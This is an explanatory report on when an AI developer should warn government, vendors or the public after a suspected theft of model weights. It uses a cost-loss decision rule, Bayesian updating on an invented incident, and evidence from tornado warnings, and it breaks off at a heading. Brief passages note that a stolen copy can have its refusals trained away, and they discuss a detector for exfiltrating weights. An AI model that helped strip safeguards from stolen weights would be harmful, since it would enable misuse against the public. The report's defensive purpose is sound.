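# When to warn defenders that AI model weights may have been stolen

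## What a developer knows when theft of model weights is suspected

Model weights are the numbers that make up an AI model, learned through months of computing and stored in very large files. Anyone with a copy of those files and enough computers can run the model. Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of data out of an organisation's systems. It leaves the original weights in place, so the developer's own model keeps working and nothing appears to be missing.

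For that reason, a company can prove that an intruder got in and still not know whether the weights were stolen. In a suspected theft, evidence makes exfiltration of the weights plausible, but investigators can neither confirm it nor rule it out. The company then has to decide whom to tell and how much evidence it needs before telling them.

### Why people outside the company would want to know

The theft of a dangerous model's weights can put people outside the company at risk, whereas the loss from other stolen secrets usually falls mostly on the company. Developers limit misuse by training models to refuse some requests, screening questions and answers with filters, and closing the accounts of people who abuse the service. The filters and account bans run on the developer's servers, so a stolen copy comes without them, and a thief with some skill can train the refusals away. The developer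 cannot recall the copy or switch it off.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the kinds of misuse that those safeguards limit. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The report also describes growing evidence that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in real cyberattacks.

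Defenders are those who could reduce the harm a stolen model does. Software vendors could search their code for the flaws the stolen model would find, and ship fixes early. Operators of power grids, hospitals and banks could install fixes they have been putting off, cut unnecessary internet connections and assign more people to monitor for attacks. DNA synthesis firms, which make genetic material to order, could check orders and customers more strictly. Government agencies could try to find out who has the stolen model.

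How much a warning would help operators depends on the attack. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), a study of 661 incidents that the security company handled in the year to October 2025, identified the exploited software flaw in 52 cases. In those cases, the attack came a median of 322 days after the vendor's advisory or fix. An operator who receives a credible warning can act on a flaw like that. But Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of a year's investigations by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, estimated that exploitation began, on average, seven days before a fix came out. When there is no fix, the operator has nothing to install, so the vendor needs to be warned first.

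### What each piece of evidence could mean

Investigators usually find traces and rarely a single decisive record. Each trace could have an innocent cause or come from theft of the weights, and often it could also come from an intruder who wanted something else.

Mandiant's annual study, *M-Trends 2026*, reports that in stolen-credential cases the first sign is typically the intruder logging on with valid credentials, which looks like normal work. If an engineer's account connects from an unusual address at three in the morning, the user may be the engineer travelling, a script she left running, or someone who bought her password. Alerts can also miss an intruder who has valid credentials. Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, suffered two break-ins in October 2026, and its customer Uber traced an incident of its own to Fireworks. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David,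 2026) reports that an intruder used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data from a cloud environment that Uber had built for the company, and Uber's alerts never fired. In 42% of Sophos' cases, the root cause was a compromised credential and nobody could establish how the attacker had obtained it.

A developer can prove that a login was stolen and still not know what the intruder was after. According to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, Fireworks linked its break-ins to "LLMJacking", in which criminals hijack a company's access to language models and resell it. At some victims, the fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day. Such a break-in would be serious for a frontier developer, but the intruder might never touch the weights.

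Storage access records, which show who opened which files, are more direct evidence. But staff and machines read weights all day: servers load them, testers run them, and backup jobs duplicate them. One more read under an engineer's name may be a job she scheduled last week, or someone may have read the files to copy them. If the record shows only that the credential listed the contents of a folder, the intruder knew where the weights were but may not have read them. A complete read of every file by a machine that has no reason to read them is much more serious, though even that may only have put a second copy elsewhere inside the company.

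Records that should exist may be missing, sometimes because intruders destroyed them. The executive edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes sophisticated groups that clear system logs and disguise changes to files, which makes it nearly impossible to reconstruct when data left. But ordinary causes are common too. Sophos found that logs were missing mainly because they were simply unavailable. Problems with how long companies kept them doubled in a year, largely because some firewalls hold only seven days of records by default, and some only 24 hours. Routers and similar devices have little storage and cannot run the usual monitoring tools, so, as Kutscher points out, they may leave investigators with few traces even of an intruder's presence. Neglect is the probable cause of a gap that covers half the company's machines and goes back to last year, but it is a less plausible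 explanation for one that begins twenty minutes after a stolen login and affects only the servers that hold the weights.

Unusual outbound traffic means that more data than normal left the network, or that data went somewhere new. Encryption usually hides the contents, so the investigator has to judge the traffic by its size, timing and destination. It could be a copy of the weights being stolen, but it could also be a backup to a second cloud provider, a delivery to a business partner, or a faulty job that sends the same data repeatedly. Timing is weak evidence of theft. In 79% of Sophos' data-theft cases, the theft happened outside business hours, but most backups also run then.

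Signs of file packaging are traces that someone bundled large files together, as people do before sending them. Engineers package weights for legitimate reasons, such as moving a model to another data centre or giving it to a testing team, and they use the same ordinary archiving programs as thieves. A work ticket or a colleague who remembers the job can usually explain why the files were packaged. If nobody in the company recognises the job, an innocent explanation is hard to find. Even then, the traces only show preparation, and a thief may have failed to get the files out.

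Several traces of a suspected theft may share one innocent cause, so four traces are not necessarily four independent pieces of evidence. A botched data migration, for example, could produce packaged files, a surge of traffic and a gap in the logs in one weekend. When a new trace turns up, an investigator has to ask whether the innocent explanation for the earlier traces would have produced it too.

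Automated detection has the same ambiguity. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found that harmless noise in serving a model would trigger the simplest check on 41% to 87% of normal responses. They built a detector that keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm at or below 1%, as long as normal traffic still resembles the traffic they calibrated it on.

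### How often investigators cannot tell

Nobody publishes statistics on suspected thefts of weights, so the closest evidence comes from incident response in general. The two main recent studies differ on how long intruders go unnoticed. Sophos reports a median of three days, while Mandiant, drawing on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, reports 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The gap probably reflects differences in the firms' clients. About 84% of Sophos' cases came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, and most involved customers whose systems it was already monitoring. Mandiant studies targeted attacks, and its median for those involving espionage was 122 days. One stealthy backdoor, BRICKSTORM, stayed in place for an average of 393 days.

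A developer that fears a foreign intelligence service should plan around the espionage figures. Many companies keep logs for 90 days. If an intruder has been inside for 122 days when someone notices, the records from the first 32 days have already expired. The company may also learn of the intrusion from someone else. Mandiant found that victims detected the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, heard of it from an outside party in 34%, and learned of it from the attacker in 14%.

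An insider is even harder to spot because insiders use their own credentials. Malicious insiders accounted for 6% of the intrusions whose starting point Mandiant could identify, and most of these insiders were North Korean IT workers whom companies had hired.

Missing logs were the second most common finding in Sophos's catch-all category, below the lack of multi-factor login checks (59% of cases) and above unprotected systems (29%). Sophos gives no percentage for missing logs, but their rank places the share between 29% and 59%, so they are common in break-ins.

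Investigators would probably be left unsure whether data was stolen much more often when the target is model weights than in ransomware cases. Sophos confirmed exfiltration in 49.8% of ransomware cases, or 53.9% including potential exfiltration. About four cases in a hundred were therefore in doubt, mostly because firewall logs were missing. Ransomware criminals want the victim to know about the theft, and in nearly half of the confirmed cases the stolen data appeared in public within 19.5 days. Someone who steals weights to use them has every reason to keep quiet, so investigators would lose this confirmation, which is the most convincing kind. In the other 46% of ransomware cases, Sophos reported no confirmed or potential theft, which does not mean it proved there was none.

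### No evidence of theft, and evidence of no theft

Breach notices often include a statement such as "we have found no evidence that data was taken". Investigators can reach this conclusion whether they searched complete records or had little left to search. The more likely the search was to find traces of any theft, the stronger the statement is as evidence that none happened.

To rule out theft, a developer needs positive evidence that the weights were not taken. Complete storage records might show that nobody read the files while the intruder was inside the network. Complete traffic records might show that far less data left the network than any usable copy of the model would take up. Either finding would let the developer call off its response, but investigators often lack logs that cover the whole period.

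The Fireworks case shows how a statement that no sign of theft has been found can mislead. The company discovered the misuse of its internal credentials on 6 October 2026. In its first bulletin, on 9 October, it confirmed only that intruders had reached some stored secrets (the keys and passwords that programs use) and said it had found no sign that model data had leaked, according to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese news report on the company's bulletins. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports the finding a month later that, for a limited set of accounts, the early October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". Both 杨 and 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, a Taiwanese report, describe the last item as incomplete model weights. Intruders had also got in again on 24 October, through a cloud provider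 that hosted Fireworks' development machines. The first bulletin may have been an honest account of what investigators had found in three days, but anyone who took it to mean that the models were safe was not corrected until a month later.

Notion, a workplace software maker and Fireworks customer, describes in *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) how the findings widened over six days. On 2 November Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test material. On 6 November Fireworks said that customer data might be involved. The final dataset, confirmed on 8 November, included transcripts of customers' chats with Notion's AI. After a break-in that summer at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) similarly reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models while the company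 was still assessing whether the intruders had reached customer data.

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The closest case since then is Fireworks, but the models involved were customers' unfinished work, and unauthorised access to weights does not prove that someone took a copy. No frontier developer appears to have confirmed the theft of its own model's weights. The public record gives a poor estimate of how often theft happens, because spies stay hidden for months, logs expire, and a company that suspects a theft has little to gain from announcing it. It also contains no past case that a developer could use to judge its own.

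### The example incident

The following incident is invented. A developer holds the weights of a model that, in the company's own tests, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used software. The testers also could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Over six days, the security team learns four things.

- Day 1: someone has used an engineer's stolen credential to reach the storage system that holds the weights. The engineer was on leave and did not log in. The team cancels the credential. The surviving records show that the intruder reached the storage, and do not show whether the intruder read the files.
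- Day 2: 30 hours of storage logs are missing, starting shortly after the login. A faulty software update had caused shorter gaps on other systems that month.
- Day 4: outbound traffic during the missing hours was abnormal. Enough data left to hold the weights, and it went to a commercial cloud provider that the developer also uses for backups.
- Day 6: an analyst finds signs of file packaging on a machine connected to the storage. The names of the files are gone, and no one on the engineering staff recognises the job.

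The developer receives no ransom demand, and nobody reports seeing the model anywhere else. The investigators think they will need several more weeks, and warn that they may never reach a firm answer because of the missing logs.

### Three notices and two errors

On any of those days, the developer could send one or more of three notices. A government report is a confidential report to a public authority, which can investigate and may know of similar break-ins elsewhere. A limited notice is a confidential warning to selected defenders, such as the vendors whose software the model is best at attacking. A public notice is an announcement to everyone, including the small hospitals and water companies that no confidential list would include, but it also tells criminals that a stolen copy may be for sale.

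The notification threshold is the strength of evidence at which a developer should, or must, send a given notice. It can differ between notices. For example, evidence too weak to justify a press release may be strong enough to justify a phone call to an agency.

The developer could raise a false alarm, warning of a theft that did not happen, or give a late warning of a real theft, after defenders could have made best use of it. Suppose the intruder in the example wanted computing power to resell and never opened the weights. A limited notice on day 1 would then have pulled security teams at dozens of firms off other work, and those teams might respond more slowly to the next warning. If instead the thief copied the weights during the missing 30 hours and the developer waits for the packaging traces, the thief will have had the model for most of a week before any vendor starts looking for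 flaws. Some delay is nearly unavoidable. In Sophos' cases, attackers exfiltrated data about two hours before anyone detected the attack, so the data was typically gone before the investigation began.

Neither assuming the worst nor waiting for proof avoids both false alarms and missed warnings. Mandiant warns that companies with gaps in their logs may have to assume and disclose the worst case. A developer that assumed the worst about its weights would warn defenders after almost any break-in near its storage, because logs are so often missing. In the example, a developer that waited for proof would need 30 hours of records that may no longer exist.

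## How the costs of false alarms and late warnings set a threshold

A developer that suspects its weights were stolen must decide whether to warn defenders before it is certain. A fruit grower faces the same kind of choice when the forecast gives a 10% chance of frost. She can pay to protect the orchard tonight or risk the crop, and her best choice depends on what protection costs and how much of the crop it would save. The same comparison sets the probability at which the developer should send each of its three notices. All figures for the example incident are illustrative.

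### The cost-loss rule

Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the rule back to a 1922 paper by the meteorologist Anders Ångström. Suppose a precaution costs C, the event it guards against would cause a loss L, and the event has probability p. Anyone who takes the precaution pays C whatever happens. Anyone who does without it pays L if the event occurs and nothing if it does not, which averages pL over many such occasions. The precaution is therefore the cheaper choice when pL is greater than C, or:

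p > C/L

For a suspected theft, p is the probability that someone copied the weights, C is the cost of a notice, and L is the loss the notice would avert if the theft is real. L is usually much smaller than the total harm the stolen model could do. If a stolen model would cause $1 billion of damage and a warning to vendors would prevent a fifth of it, L is $200 million. Richardson also covers precautions that protect only partly, where the user divides the precaution's cost by the part of the loss it can prevent.

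Many real users have low C/L ratios. Richardson collects estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchardists, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A raisin grower with a ratio of 0.03 should act on a 4% chance of rain, even though it will not rain 24 times out of 25.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. They price the villagers' response at $60 (six people for an hour at $10 each) and the loss at $600 (three sheep at $200 each). The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the probability of a wolf is above 10%. He could follow this rule correctly and still have up to 90% of his alarms turn out false, but the villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

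False alarms would remain even with better probabilities. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses the cost-loss rule to decide when to send an answer for review before releasing it. Even an ideal forecaster who knows the true probability of a fault incurs some avoidable expense, because they don't know the outcome.

Engineers arrived at the same rule through signal detection theory, which began as a way to tell electronic signals from noise. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain it with medical tests. Healthy eyes and eyes with glaucoma have overlapping ranges of pressure, so wherever a doctor sets the cut-off, some healthy people will be above it or some sick people below it. In their mammography example, doctors who act on a 5% probability of cancer catch 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of every 100 healthy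 women. If they act at 2%, they catch 95 cancers and alarm 50 healthy women. The mammograms are equally accurate in both cases, and the better cut-off depends on how bad each error is.

CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, proposes the same framework for security decisions, where information is nearly always limited and some misclassification is inevitable. With the evidence it already has, a developer can reduce one kind of error only by risking more of the other. To reduce both, it needs better evidence, which it could get by keeping its logs for longer, for example.

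### What a notice costs and what it can avert

Recipients bear most of the cost of a limited notice. If nobody stole the weights, their security teams spend days searching code and watching for attacks that are not coming. Suppose the developer in the example warns 40 vendors and operators, and each spends $400,000 of staff time, for a total of $16 million. Another $4 million covers two harms that are harder to measure. Recipients may take the next warning less seriously, and the notice may leak to the intruder, who could then destroy traces, move the copy, or use it before the defenders are ready.

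A public notice does more harm than a private one. The developer's share price may fall, customers may leave, and regulators and plaintiffs may demand documents. According to Mandiant, a company that must disclose the worst case because its logs have gaps risks severe regulatory and reputational damage. Thousands of organisations would also start emergency work, though many of them have nothing the stolen model could attack.

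L includes the attacks and dangerous DNA orders that warned defenders stop, and whatever an agency achieves by tracing the stolen copy. It is an average over everything a thief might do, including doing nothing with the weights. Each row of the table counts only what its notice adds to the notices in the rows above.

| Notice | Added cost, C ($ million) | Added benefit if the theft is real, L ($ million) | Threshold, C/L |
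|---|---|---|---|
| Government report | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5% |
| Limited notice | 20 | 200 | 10% |
| Public notice | 100 | 150 | 67% |

Counting only the costs and benefits that each notice adds matters most for the public notice. If the developer compared sending all three notices with sending none, it would divide $120.5 million by $450 million and get a threshold of 27%. A probability of 40% would exceed that threshold. But at that probability, the public notice would add $100 million of cost for an expected benefit of $60 million, so the developer would do better to send only the other two. Swets and colleagues likewise suggest setting two or three thresholds at once when the decision-maker can choose among graded actions.

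Lost credibility is hard to include in C because it reduces the value of later warnings. Roulston and Smith model this by assuming that fewer people obey warnings when forecasters issue them at lower probabilities. In their simplest version, the best threshold for a very cheap precaution rises from near zero to about 58%, close to the 60% the UK Met Office used for its early warnings of severe weather. But when confident forecasts are rare and users are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saves less than 5%, because those users ignore nearly all warnings anyway.

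A few dozen security teams that receive one such notice in several years, with the odds stated, will probably tire of warnings more slowly than the general public. This is a reason to keep the threshold for the limited notice near C/L and to be more cautious about issuing the public one. However, the measured effects of false alarms in existing warning services are a better guide than this model.

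### From evidence to a probability

Forensic scientists have a standard method for combining pieces of evidence, based on Bayes' rule. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) gives it in this form:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

Odds are another way of writing a probability. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, because the event happens in one case for every 19 in which it does not. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the theft happened than if it did not. Under a European guideline quoted by NIST, the US standards institute, forensic experts should assess the findings this way and leave the judgment on the competing explanations to others. In a company, the log specialist could estimate the ratio for a gap in the logs, and whoever leads the response could combine it with everything else.

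Suppose that on day 1 of the example, the response team knows only that someone used a stolen credential to reach the storage system. The team puts the probability of theft at 5%.

On day 2 it finds that 30 hours of logs are missing. It judges that a gap like this would turn up in 30% of real thefts and in 10% of intrusions where nobody took the weights. The second figure is as high as it is because the faulty software update had already caused gaps elsewhere. The ratio of the two figures is 3, so the odds of theft triple from 1 to 19 to 3 to 19, which is a probability of 14%. It would be a serious mistake to read the ratio as odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% probability of theft, because that ignores how improbable theft was to begin with.

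The abnormal traffic on day 4 would appear in 80% of thefts and 20% of the other intrusions, so it multiplies the odds of theft by 4, to 12 to 19, a probability of 39%. The signs of unexplained file packaging found on day 6 would appear in 50% of thefts and 10% of the other intrusions. They multiply the odds by 5, to 60 to 19, which raises the probability of theft to 76%.

On these figures, the probability on day 1 is ten times the threshold for a government report. It passes the threshold for a limited notice on day 2 and the threshold for a public notice on day 6. The limited notice would go out at a probability of 14%, when the chance of a false alarm is 86%. A high false alarm rate is normal for warnings about rare and damaging events. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* finds that officials who accept at most a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane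 strikes must also accept that at least 76% of evacuations will be false alarms, and over 90% in some places.

The team can also ask how much evidence each notice needs. Swets and colleagues give the formula, which Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived in 1954. In the terms used here, a false alarm costs C and a correct warning gains L − C, so the evidence must have a combined likelihood ratio of at least:

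(odds against theft on day 1) × C/(L − C)

The threshold for the limited notice is 19 × 20/180, or about 2.1, and the missing logs alone exceed it. For the public notice, the threshold is 19 × 100/50, or 38, and the evidence reaches it only with the file packaging, which brings the combined ratio to 60. For the government report, the threshold is about 0.1, so the developer should report on day 1 unless it has evidence that is ten times more probable without a theft than with one.

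All this assumes that each new trace is independent of the earlier ones. Swets and colleagues warn that counting the same information twice doubles its effect and distorts the estimate. In the example, the faulty update could have stopped both the logging and a nightly backup. When the backup resumed, it would have sent several days of data at once, which would look like abnormal traffic. If the team already suspects the update because of the missing logs, the surge should surprise them less.

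Suppose the surge is then only twice as probable with a theft as without one. The joint ratio for the logs and the traffic is 6 instead of 12, and the probability on day 4 is 24% instead of 39%. That is still well above the threshold for the limited notice. But the file packaging now raises the probability to only 61%, which is below the threshold for the public notice, so this one shared cause reverses the decision to issue it.

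### When to wait for a better answer

The cost-loss rule compares warning now with never warning, but a developer can also warn tomorrow. Regnier and Harr make the same point about storms in *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*. In their model, the decision-maker chooses between protecting and waiting every six hours as the forecast changes, and should protect only if C is below pL minus the value of waiting. In *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall* (2006), they estimated that planning for better forecasts would save up to 8% compared with applying the cost-loss rule afresh each time, in examples set in Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas.

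For a suspected theft, assume that a check lasting d days would settle whether someone took the weights, and that each day of delay forfeits an amount k of the benefit of warning. The developer has two options:

- If it warns now, the expected net benefit is pL − C.
- If it waits and warns only when the check confirms a theft, the expected net benefit is p(L − kd − C).

Waiting is better when the second amount is larger. After pL cancels from both sides, the condition is pkd < C(1 − p), or:

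d < C(1 − p)/(pk)

The expected saving from not sending a false alarm is C(1 − p), and the expected loss from warning late if the theft is real is pkd. The developer should wait as long as C(1 − p) is larger than pkd.

Suppose k is $10 million a day for the limited notice. At the 14% probability of theft estimated on day 2, waiting for the check is worthwhile if it takes less than 12.7 days. At 39%, the day 4 estimate, the limit falls to 3.2 days. If the logs and the traffic share a cause and the true probability is 24%, the limit is 6.3 days. At 76%, the limit is about 15 hours.

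The developer can be right to wait even when p is above the threshold, because the threshold only establishes that warning is better than never warning. When p is just above 10%, the expected benefit of warning at once barely exceeds the $20 million cost. A check that ruled out theft would save that $20 million, so almost any check that finishes within 18 days is worth waiting for. After that, the remaining benefit of a warning would be less than $20 million, so even a confirmed theft would no longer justify it.

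On day 4, for example, the cloud provider could probably tell the developer whose account received the data. If it was the developer's own backup account, the traffic was innocent, and if it was a stranger's, theft is almost certain. Suppose the answer would settle whether the weights were stolen. Warning at once has an expected net value of $57 million. If the provider answers in two days, waiting is worth $62 million, so the developer should wait. If the provider insists on a court order and takes five days, waiting is worth only $50 million, so the developer should warn first and keep asking.

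The justifiable delay is much shorter for a government report because sending one has so little downside. With the same k and a probability of 5%, waiting is worthwhile only if the check takes less than a day.

The constant k is a simplification. A hurricane has a forecast landfall, but a thief could start using the model within hours or spend weeks finding enough computers to run it. Defenders can also make waiting safer by preparing. *What Is Six Hours Worth?* estimates that, for storm decisions that need 48 to 72 hours of lead time, each six-hour reduction in that lead time can lower the false alarm rate by more than 10% in some regions. A developer that has already agreed on contacts and drafted its notices could use the time saved for one more check.

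### Unknown priors

The analysis above assumes a 5% probability on day 1, but nobody has the data to support that figure. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 40% of its 2025 investigations. That rate is far too high for the weights of a frontier model because it covers any kind of data, and in many cases the thieves took credentials or network information to help them get further in. Richardson recommends that weather forecasters who are regularly too confident correct their probabilities against past outcomes, but developers have no record of how suspected weight thefts turned out.

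The likelihood ratios are open to a similar objection. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, argue that Bayesian decision theory applies to a person's own judgments and does not justify giving one expert's ratio to someone else as if it were a measurement. They want experts to show how much the ratio changes under different reasonable assumptions.

This objection is a good reason not to report "76%" as though someone had measured it. It matters less for the decision, because the developer can check whether the decision changes across the plausible range. The table repeats the calculation for three starting points.

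| Evidence so far | Start at 1% | Start at 5% | Start at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1: stolen credential | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Day 2: missing logs | 3% | 14% | 43% |
| Day 4: abnormal traffic | 11% | 39% | 75% |
| Day 6: file packaging | 38% | 76% | 94% |

The probability passes the 0.5% threshold for the government report on day 1 in every column. It passes the threshold for the limited notice on day 4 if the team starts at 1%, day 2 if it starts at 5%, and day 1 if it starts at 20%, so a twentyfold difference in the prior changes the date by three days. It never reaches the threshold for the public notice from a 1% start, but does so on day 6 from 5% and on day 4 from 20%. Halving all three likelihood ratios has a similar effect to starting with a lower prior. From a 5% start, the probability reaches 14% on day 4 and 28% on day 6, which is high enough for the limited notice but far too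 low for the public one.

So the developer can send the first two notices even if reasonable people inside the company disagree about the prior, but it has much less basis for a public notice while they still disagree.

### Losses that nobody can price

Some of the losses in L have market prices, and analysts can estimate others. According to PreventionWeb, a United Nations website on disaster risk, a team modeling storm preparation at military bases put the average economic cost of an injury at $133,066. The team estimated savings ranging from about $200,000 per storm at smaller bases to more than $70 million at larger ones. Nobody can confidently estimate the losses from a biological attack that a stolen model made possible.

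The developer can often decide whether to warn without a precise estimate of L, the harm a notice would avert in a real theft. At a 14% probability of theft, a limited notice that costs $20 million is worthwhile if L is more than $147 million, so the team only has to judge whether L exceeds that amount. The rule for how long to wait doesn't require L at all, because L cancels out and only the daily loss k remains.

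A very large loss can still distort the result. If L is nearly infinite, C/L is nearly zero, and the developer would have to warn everyone after every odd login. To avoid this, L should count only the loss that the notice would prevent. Suppose a stolen model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a $1 trillion disaster, and a warning to DNA synthesis firms would cut that chance by a tenth. The warning then adds $10 million to L, which hardly changes the threshold. But if the chance is 1 in 100, the warning adds $1 billion, and the threshold for the limited notice falls from 10% to 1.7%. The developer should then consider sending that notice on day 1. The right figure may well be unknown, in which case the calculation can show what the disagreement is about but can't settle it.

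Average cost may also be the wrong thing to minimise. Lecture notes for the University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540* point out that the chance of a catastrophe that would ruin the client may be too small to exceed the cost/loss ratio. To deal with this, Richardson replaces money with utility, a measure of how good or bad each outcome is for the person deciding. He gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst 0. To place an outcome in between, he would ask the user to choose between having it for certain and gambling on the best or the worst. A user who dreads the worst outcome will take protection at a probability below C/L. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, this is a reason to set the thresholds for confidential notices lower than the dollar figures imply.

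### Costs that fall on other people

The thresholds in the example count everyone's costs and benefits. A developer that considered only its own would warn much too late. It might bear $4 million of the $20 million cost of a limited notice and receive $5 million of the $200 million benefit, through fewer lawsuits. Its threshold would then be 80% instead of 10%. For a public notice, it might bear $80 million in costs and gain $20 million, so it would lose money by issuing the notice even if theft were proven.

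The developer could also be biased toward warning too often. If a law punished silence but never false alarms, the developer would have reason to warn after every suspicious login, since the vendors would pay the $16 million. The developer therefore should not choose the figures alone. An agency or a group of defenders could agree on the costs with the developer before any incident, when nobody yet knows whose share price it would affect.

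Recipients can correct part of the problem if the notice includes the probability. In Richardson's analysis, each user acts at their own cost/loss ratio. A vendor that can search its code for $50,000 and might avert a $5 million loss should search once the probability reaches 1%. A hospital that would have to spend $1 million taking systems offline to avert a $4 million loss should wait until it reaches 25%. At 14%, a notice that tells both to act is wrong for the hospital. Roulston and Smith add that stating probabilities spares forecasters from having to guess their users' costs and their patience with false alarms, as they must when they issue warnings without probabilities.

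Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, cite earlier studies in which people made better decisions when given numerical risks than when given a single best guess, though their decisions still fell short of the best possible. The developer still needs its own threshold for sending the notice, because a hospital cannot weigh a probability it has not received.

### Checks that never settle the matter

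The waiting rule assumes that the check will give an answer, which the investigators in the example may never get. Suppose the check has only a chance r of settling the question, and that otherwise the probability stays where it was and the developer sends the notice late. As long as a late notice would still be worth sending, the limit on waiting shrinks in proportion:

d < rC(1 − p)/(pk)

If r is 25%, the limit at 14% falls from 12.7 days to 3.2, and the limit at 39% falls from 3.2 days to about 19 hours. If the check cannot settle anything, r is zero and the developer gains nothing by waiting, so it should warn as soon as the probability is above the threshold. Missing logs therefore shorten the time a developer can justify investigating before it warns anyone, though companies may be tempted to treat them as a reason to keep looking.

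Investigations also overrun. Under the rule, only the days remaining count, so a check that is always two days from finishing would justify waiting forever. To prevent this, a developer that decides to wait can set a deadline and send the notice then if the investigation is unfinished. It can keep investigating after sending the notice, and tell the recipients if the alarm turns out to be false.

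## Warning services that live with false alarms: tornado warnings, Apple and CISA

In the example incident, the $20 million cost of a limited notice includes a guess at the cost of recipients taking the next warning less seriously. Researchers have tried to measure this effect for tornado warnings in the United States, most of which are false alarms, but their results conflict. Two cyber security services, one run by Apple and the other by the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also warn people without waiting for proof.

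### How often tornado warnings are wrong

The National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. Its false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that are false alarms. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) gives the official goal as 71% or less, which the service met in nine of the last 12 years it covers. Older estimates put the ratio at 74% or 75%. About seven in ten warnings are therefore false alarms even when the service meets its goal.

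Over the same 12 years, the service consistently missed its two other goals, which are to warn of at least 72% of tornado activity and to give at least 13 minutes' notice. IDA, the research institute that carried out the evaluation, repeats that finding in its summary, *Tracking Tornado Forecasting and Warning Performance* (2025). According to research cited by Lim, Liu and Egnoto in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), false alarms have become less common since 2012, but the service has also detected fewer tornadoes and given shorter notice. They attribute the change to a greater emphasis on avoiding false alarms. Similarly, a doctor who raises the cut-off for a positive mammogram gets fewer false alarms but misses more cancers.

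### Whether false alarms weaken the next warning

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the country with different false alarm ratios, controlling for factors such as the tornado's strength and how much notice people had. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between places), a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. They also estimated that extra notice saves about as many lives as are lost to extra false alarms, so the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to give more notice, or the reverse.

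Deaths are only indirect evidence of how people respond to a warning. A region with many false alarms might also have flimsier houses or fewer shelters, and a regression can adjust only for measured differences. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 households within about a month of one of 17 storms or warnings between 2008 and 2010 and asked what people had done. In counties with higher false alarm ratios, people were less likely to have taken any protective action. Their coefficients imply that when the ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds of acting were about 18% lower and the odds of sheltering about 39% lower. The researchers urge caution about this result, and only 11% of the phone numbers they sampled led to an interview.

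The same people had little idea how often their warnings were wrong. About 65% rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the actual false-alarm ratio was above 50% in most of the counties. Trainor and colleagues found no relationship between a county's actual ratio and people's impression of it after controlling for other factors, and the impression did not predict what people did. The Weather Service doesn't announce afterwards that a warning was false, or why, so people have to work it out for themselves.

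Errors could affect behaviour by lowering trust. In *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015), Ripberger, Silva and colleagues found in a large regional survey that people who thought their warning system inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less, and that those with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter in a hypothetical tornado. An earlier conference version describes an internet survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions in September 2012. Both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust. A developer that stays silent to protect its credibility could therefore lose it anyway if the theft later comes to light.

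Lim and colleagues found almost the opposite. They surveyed 4,162 adults in 12 southeastern states in the summer of 2016 and matched the answers to five years of warnings in each county. In the average county, about 88% of warnings were false alarms, but respondents put the figure at 39%. Neither the actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings in a county predicted whether people said they had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess them. Respondents also reported much more relief and gratitude than anger. Lim and colleagues conclude that a forecaster who is undecided about a tornado warning should issue it.

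### Why the tornado studies disagree

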